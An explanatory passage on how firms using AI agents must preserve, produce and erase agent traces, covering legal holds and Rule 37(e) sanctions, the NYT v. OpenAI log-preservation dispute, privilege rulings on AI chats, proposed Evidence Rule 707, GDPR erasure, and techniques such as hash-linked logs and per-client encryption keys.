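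Both could be right, since storing a record costs much less than finding and reading it. Three years of letters produce 150,000 traces. If a lawsuit concerned all of them and a lawyer spent 15 minutes on each, reading them would take 37,500 hours. The cost of storage is therefore a poor reason to delete traces, but a broker needs to be able to search them by client, date and subject. Otherwise it may have to review thousands of irrelevant traces to find the few that matter.

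### Legal holds and sanctions

A US firm must impose a legal hold once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and the hold covers agent traces as well as letters. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026) explains that courts treat prompts, outputs and usage logs like any other electronic information for this purpose.

Suppose a client complains that a letter from the agent misstated a fee, and threatens to sue. The broker must preserve the letter and its trace, the version of the standing instructions in use when the agent wrote it, and the gate's settings and decisions. If other clients may have received the same mistake, the hold should cover their letters too. For a hold, a broker normally tells employees not to delete anything, but an agent that deletes old files won't see the notice, so the broker has to remove its permission to delete. The broker should also copy the agent's memory,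 which the next run could overwrite.

The broker usually can't preserve a rented model, because the supplier controls it. If the supplier plans to retire the version that wrote the letter, the broker can ask for an extension. It can also rerun the disputed case while the model is still available and save the results. Those results are evidence too, even if they hurt the broker's case.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits what a court can do if the broker loses the trace anyway. If the broker failed to take reasonable steps to keep the trace and can't replace it, the consequences depend on harm and intent:

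- If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. It might let the client present evidence to the jury about the missing trace.
- If the broker acted with the intent to deprive the client of the evidence, the court can presume that the trace was unfavourable or tell the jury to do so. It can even decide the case in the client's favour.

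The more severe sanctions require intent, so a broker that forgets to switch off a 90-day deletion schedule would probably face only the milder ones. Intent is much easier to prove if a manager shortens the schedule the day after receiving the complaint. Deleting traces on a routine schedule before anyone expects a lawsuit doesn't break Rule 37(e), though it can still break Rule 17a-4 if the traces were required records.

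### The dispute over OpenAI's chat logs

A dispute between The New York Times and OpenAI shows how broad a preservation order can be. The Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and worried that evidence was being lost because OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them.

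On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered consumer accounts and many companies that used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

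OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already set aside and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The parties then fought over how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. The Times first asked for 120 million, and they settled on a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later offered to search the sample and produce only the chats that involved the publishers' work, because it considered nearly all the others irrelevant. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing details that identified users. Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The court considered the sampling, the removal of identifying details and an existing confidentiality order enough to protect users' privacy.

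A firm that rents a model can therefore lose control over when its data is deleted because of a lawsuit it has no part in. The best protection is a contract under which the supplier stores nothing, such as those that Judge Wang's order did not affect. The firm then holds the only copy of its traces, so it must save each one during the run.

### Privilege and evidence

In US law, attorney-client privilege usually lets a litigant withhold confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. Two federal rulings from February 2026 reached different results on whether these protections cover conversations with AI.

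In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud defendant used the consumer version of Claude to prepare documents about his defence, then sent them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied, because Claude isn't a lawyer, its supplier's privacy terms didn't provide for confidentiality, and the lawyers hadn't told the defendant to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented woman hand over her ChatGPT material, which the judge treated as work product. Entering the material into ChatGPT didn't waive the protection, because that isn't the same as disclosing it to an opponent.

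Diamond and Sheridan mention an argument that *Heppner* supports treating prompts as communications, since using AI could defeat privilege only if people at the supplier could read the prompts. This inference is weak because Judge Rakoff also relied on the absence of a lawyer, which would have defeated the privilege even if nobody at the supplier could read the prompts.

The letter agent's ordinary traces have nothing to do with legal advice, so neither protection is likely to cover them. If a manager asks an agent, after something goes wrong, whether last month's fee letters broke the law, the answer may become evidence against the broker. The broker would have a better claim to protection if its lawyers directed the work and used a service with strong confidentiality terms, but two trial-court rulings are too few to rely on.

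Producing a trace in court does not guarantee that the court will accept it as proof. A log showing that the agent sent a letter at 14:32 raises familiar questions about whether the log is genuine and the software reliable. An agent's conclusion, such as a finding that a deviation was minor, is more like an expert's opinion, except that nobody can cross-examine the agent.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover conclusions of this kind. It would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The party would have to show that the output was based on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the methods were reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal courts' rule-making committee published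 the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. If adopted, the rule would take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. A drug plant that wanted to rely on its agent's rating would then need test results for that kind of deviation and that version of the model, so it has another reason to keep test reports for as long as it keeps the traces.

### Deleting personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. People can also ask a firm to erase their data. A full trace of an agent's work is hard to reconcile with these duties because an agent may read a client's entire file to answer one question about a fee, and the trace would then store the whole file.

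The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where EU or member state law requires the firm to keep the data, or where the firm needs it for legal claims. An EU investment firm can therefore refuse to erase a client's order history during the five-year retention period. The exception for legal obligations doesn't cover those under US law, so a US broker subject to the GDPR because it serves clients in France can't use it to justify keeping letters under Rule 17a-4. The broker would have to argue that its legitimate interest in obeying US law outweighs the client's objection, which is less certain to succeed.

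Traces are hardest to justify keeping when no law requires them. A firm has a better case if it keeps them for a stated period to investigate complaints and has evidence of how long complaints take to arrive. If almost all complaints arrive within 18 months, the firm will struggle to justify keeping traces for ten years. Possible future need is a poor reason to keep a client's medical history for six years.

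Keeping personal data also has a drawback under US law. Saurack points out that the SEC's amended Regulation S-P requires brokers to notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their data, including access through a supplier. If thieves copied an archive of complete traces, they might get the client files as well as the letters.

The most effective remedy is to limit what enters the trace. If the letter agent needs a client's fee schedule and last three messages, the host program should send it only those parts of the file. This also reduces what the agent could disclose by mistake.

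The firm can then store the documents separately from the log. Each log entry would record the document and version the agent read, along with its hash. When the firm is free to erase a client's document, it deletes one copy instead of searching 300 traces for fragments. The log still shows that the agent read something at 14:29, and the chain of hashes remains intact. After the deletion, the firm can no longer prove what the document contained, so it should first check for legal holds and required retention periods. Some log entries will also contain personal data, such as a tool call with a client's name and account number, and the firm needs a way to delete that data too.

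Nobody can delete a document from unalterable storage before its retention period ends, so material that a firm may have to erase sooner, such as reasoning text that quotes a client's file, should be in ordinary storage with its own deletion date. For the rest, the firm can encrypt each client's material with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. It must protect the keys until then, because losing one would make required records unreadable.

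A firm also has to erase client data held outside the archive. The letter agent's memory may still contain a note that a former client "prefers not to hear about fees", and the supplier may have a copy of the conversation. A firm can test its process by creating a fictitious client, letting the agent write to that client for a week and then requesting erasure. If the client's name is still in the agent's memory or a supplier's log a month later, the deletion schedule is incomplete.
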